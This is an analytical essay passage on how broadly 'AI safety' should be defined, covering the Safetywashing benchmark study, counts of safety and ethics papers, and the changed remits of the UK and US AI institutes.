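Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that researchers could still set priorities if AI safety covered everything from biased hiring tools to human extinction. In their view, work on catastrophe would lose only its *automatic* priority. Researchers would still put it first if it prevents more harm than other work, and if it doesn't, those who limit the field to catastrophe are already wrong to favor it.

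The logic is sound, but it makes the strong assumption that whoever chooses knows what each project is worth. If they do, choosing from a longer list can't produce a worse result than choosing from a shorter one. The imagined community ranks projects by expected harm reduction, which real funders can only guess at.

Suppose one project has a one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a million deaths, and another will reliably save 100 people. The first prevents 1,000 deaths on average, but a committee that insists on solid evidence would always fund the second. A budget reserved for preventing catastrophes would correct that error. But if the true chance is one in 100,000, the first project prevents only ten deaths on average, and the reserved money would be better spent on the second. Nobody can measure such chances well enough to know which mistake is more common.

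Medicine covers both acne and cancer, and funders can give cancer more money without removing acne from the field, because they set separate budgets for each. This suggests that a definition of AI safety doesn't have to rank harms either, provided that somebody does.

The comparison also counts against Harding and Kirk-Giannini's more ambitious conclusions, that there should be no separate discipline devoted to existential risk and that AI companies should stop having separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. Cancer specialists have their own journals and departments, and this doesn't harm skin specialists. Shared conferences would probably help with problems that have the same causes, such as hate speech and bomb instructions. But work on biological weapons needs secrecy that work on biased loan decisions doesn't, so some separation is reasonable.

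### Power, legitimacy and justice

Even the broad conception leaves out some moral questions about AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that questions of power and legitimacy don't fit naturally into the language of harm. Suppose a city lets a company's model allocate public housing, and the model does it more accurately than officials did. Residents may still ask who gave the company that authority and how they can challenge a decision. Someone refused a home may deserve an explanation even if it prevents no future mistakes. Holding a developer to account can also be a matter of justice for people it has already hurt, whether or not it protects anyone else.

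So people could still have good reason to reject a system that is safe in the sense of S, with every risk at a tolerable level. Gradual disempowerment could take away people's means to meet basic needs, which is plainly a harm. It could also take away their say in decisions that turn out well, which is mostly a question of legitimacy, and a research field defined by harm could overlook that loss.

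### The case for a narrower field

People who want the field to concentrate on catastrophe point first to the scale of the possible harm. Dalrymple and others, quoted by Harding and Kirk-Giannini, describe the AI safety problem as a threat to the survival of the human species or a risk of its permanent disempowerment. They then argue that such a catastrophe would be irreversible. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once everyone is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". Silva (2026) quotes this remark in *Whose Safety?*, along with a similar one by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who called replacement by smarter digital intelligence a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination.

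Another reason to fund research on catastrophic risks is that they are neglected. When a chatbot is biased or abusive, people complain, sue or stop using it, so companies have some incentive to fix it. A danger that has never occurred doesn't create this pressure, and an extra researcher may achieve more where few others work.

Tegmark's remark doesn't address how likely extinction is or which research would make it less likely.

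Silva objects to the ranking itself. She argues that racism against Black people, which was used to justify slavery and colonialism, has been catastrophic by any reasonable measure, and that the line between "catastrophe" and "bias" depends on who is harmed rather than how severely. The laboratories' written thresholds don't distinguish between victims in this way. But a requirement that the harm come from a single incident excludes most discrimination, so neutrally worded thresholds can still have unequal effects.

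The remaining argument is that a broad label lets easy work pass as safety research.

### The safetywashing study

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested whether scores on safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) measure anything beyond general ability. They calculated one ability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on a dozen ability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The score was the single combination of results that best captured the differences between models, and it accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation. They then compared the models' ranking on ability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. Safety benchmarks are scored so that higher means safer, so a negative correlation means that abler models tended to do worse on safety.

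| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising stronger AI (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving conversational answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
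| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

For comparison, the ability benchmarks correlated with each other at about 0.68 on average. Roughly half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with ability. A company could therefore train a bigger model, see its ethics score rise and announce progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing. They blame public relations, researchers who describe ordinary work as safety to win grants, and a habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety research.

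The weapons benchmark's scoring almost guarantees its result, because a model loses points for knowing more. A property with a high correlation can still matter. If a model recommends fewer wrong doses because it knows more medicine, patients are safer. But that improvement would probably have come without any safety research, so the study is more useful for deciding where to spend research money than for judging which systems are safe.

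The study is often useful to people who want AI safety to be a narrow field, but it doesn't specifically support the Catastrophic Conception. Three bias benchmarks passed its test, while two benchmarks used in research on supervising superhuman AI, including QuALITY, failed. Easy work can pass as safety research whether it addresses catastrophic risks or other harms.

The models in the study are long out of date, but later research has found similar problems. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) collected results from 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Scores on some safety benchmarks again tracked the models' ability. Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing, such as bias or refusal of harmful requests, often ranked the models quite differently. The scoring method could matter more than the subject, since benchmarks that used an AI model as the judge tended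 to give similar results whatever they were supposed to test.

In one question from BBQ, a widely used bias test, a man and a woman go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that picks the man may be prejudiced, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models, so some companies may be presenting better reasoning as greater fairness.

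Tests of AI agents have the same problem. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and Shang found that three agent-safety benchmarks ranked the same 18 models differently. Two of the benchmarks had seemed negatively correlated across only seven models (−0.64), but the correlation disappeared across all 18 (0.02). Correlations based on a few dozen models, including those in the safetywashing study, therefore deserve some caution.

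A broad field also needs a way to weigh harms against each other. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) reports that agent benchmarks cover many risks but rarely weight failures by severity. An agent that deletes a holiday photo might lose as many points as one that empties a savings account. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) review 210 safety benchmarks and recommend better measures of probability and an explicit account of what tests can't measure. Until researchers develop such measures, they will mostly be unable to meet Harding and Kirk-Giannini's ideal of ranking every project by the harm it prevents.

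### What researchers publish

Counts of published research give very different pictures of the field, largely because the people counting define it differently.

For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases of mainly peer-reviewed research for AI papers whose titles, abstracts or keywords contained forms of "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers linked to 11 influential works, screened nearly 2,800 in total and kept 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The most common type was noise and outliers, where, for example, errors in the data cause a classifier to fail. The least common was undesirable behaviour, which included the few papers directly about existential risk. They conclude that AI safety is a much broader field than its public image suggests and that it continues older work on the safety of technology.

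That conclusion is right about the research they collected, but their search method made it more likely. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data whose writers may never have thought of themselves as safety researchers. The search also ended in November 2023 and mostly missed company research and online forums, where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. The review is good evidence that a broad field could exist, but weaker evidence of how people who call themselves safety researchers define the field.

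Silva chose a narrower definition of safety, close to the one in the companies' frameworks, and had an AI model sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), slightly more than the 1,213 on AI ethics. Of the 2,182 safety papers, only 11 per cent mentioned harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers, and none named Black communities.

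This is partly because the definitions placed most research on social bias under ethics. Silva acknowledges this and adds a check that doesn't depend on the categories. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. The others included studies that found that toxic-language filters, which are a safety measure, harmed speakers of African American English.

Even with the narrow definition, few safety papers dealt directly with catastrophe. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability (how models work inside), attacks on models, or training models to behave well. Only 28 were mainly about scheming, dangerous capabilities, biological risk or the control of untrustworthy models. This gives some support to the argument from neglect. But 28 is a low estimate of the relevant work, because interpretability research may also help prevent a catastrophe and laboratories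 publish a lot outside conferences.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability published by five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of company papers dealt with high-stakes matters in actual use, such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial advice.

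Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to commercial incentives, since a company may not want to publicise harm from its own product. That seems plausible, but the universities' share was only 6 per cent, and they had no product to protect. They more likely lacked access to records of how people use chatbots, which the companies hold. The count also excludes system cards, which contain many of the companies' tests for ordinary harms.

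Researchers are divided too. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, examined 6,442 papers and found that 83 per cent of collaborations were within safety or within ethics. Just 5 per cent of papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two fields. Still, about half of the researchers with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, so the division is less complete than it appears from collaborations alone.

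### The remits of public institutes

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 with a fairly broad remit that included AI's effects on society. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chair said security had been its focus from the start, which suggests the new name partly described existing work.

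The AI Security Institute has kept studying some social questions. It still describes its task as understanding the "capabilities and impacts of advanced AI", and its featured work includes large experiments on how chatbots persuade people.

Its budget has continued to grow. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an extra £120 million for the institute. Under the same "AI Security" heading, the government will spend £165 million on biosecurity and £130 million on two cyber defence projects. It set aside far less, £10 million a year, to study how AI will change jobs, though the comparison is rough because the sums may cover different periods.

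In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its purpose. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the old institute's aim of advancing "the understanding and mitigation of risks of advanced AI". The new center is meant to agree voluntary tests with companies, concentrating on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is also meant to examine foreign AI systems for hidden weaknesses and covert influence, and to oppose foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome to American companies. Lutnick did not list loss of control among the risks, so the center's remit is narrower than most laboratories' frameworks even on catastrophic risks.

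Both governments dropped the word "safety" but kept the work on weapons and cyberattacks. People who want to broaden the meaning of "AI safety" may find that funding now goes to "security" instead.

### Definitions and the movement of money

The clearest evidence that definitions affect research comes from institutions that write them into instructions. When the British government tells an institute not to focus on bias, its staff will presumably work on it less. A new agreement at the American institute would also have changed the work of outside researchers who joined under it. Wired reported in March 2025 that the institute had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of these partners, and had asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

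Even here, the definition may not be the underlying cause, because both governments had new political priorities that could have changed both the names and the budgets. Ministers could still have spent the £165 million on biosecurity if Britain had kept the old name.

The publication counts show only correlation. Safety papers multiplied after 2022, when companies also released much more capable chatbots, which gave researchers new things to study and new reasons to worry. The counts also don't establish the claim, often made by critics of the focus on extinction, that safety took resources from ethics. Ethics papers rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025 in Silva's data, and their share of all papers grew slightly, though it fell at the technical conferences. Ethics might have grown faster without competition from safety, but the totals can't show whether it would have.

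Comparing funders would give better evidence. Suppose one funder narrows its definition of safety and the share of its grants that go to work on bias falls from 20 to 5 per cent, while the share at a similar funder that kept its old wording falls from 20 to 15 per cent over the same period. The new definition might then account for ten points of the first funder's fifteen-point drop. Funders could make such comparisons possible by publishing rejected applications, with the applicants' permission, as well as grants.
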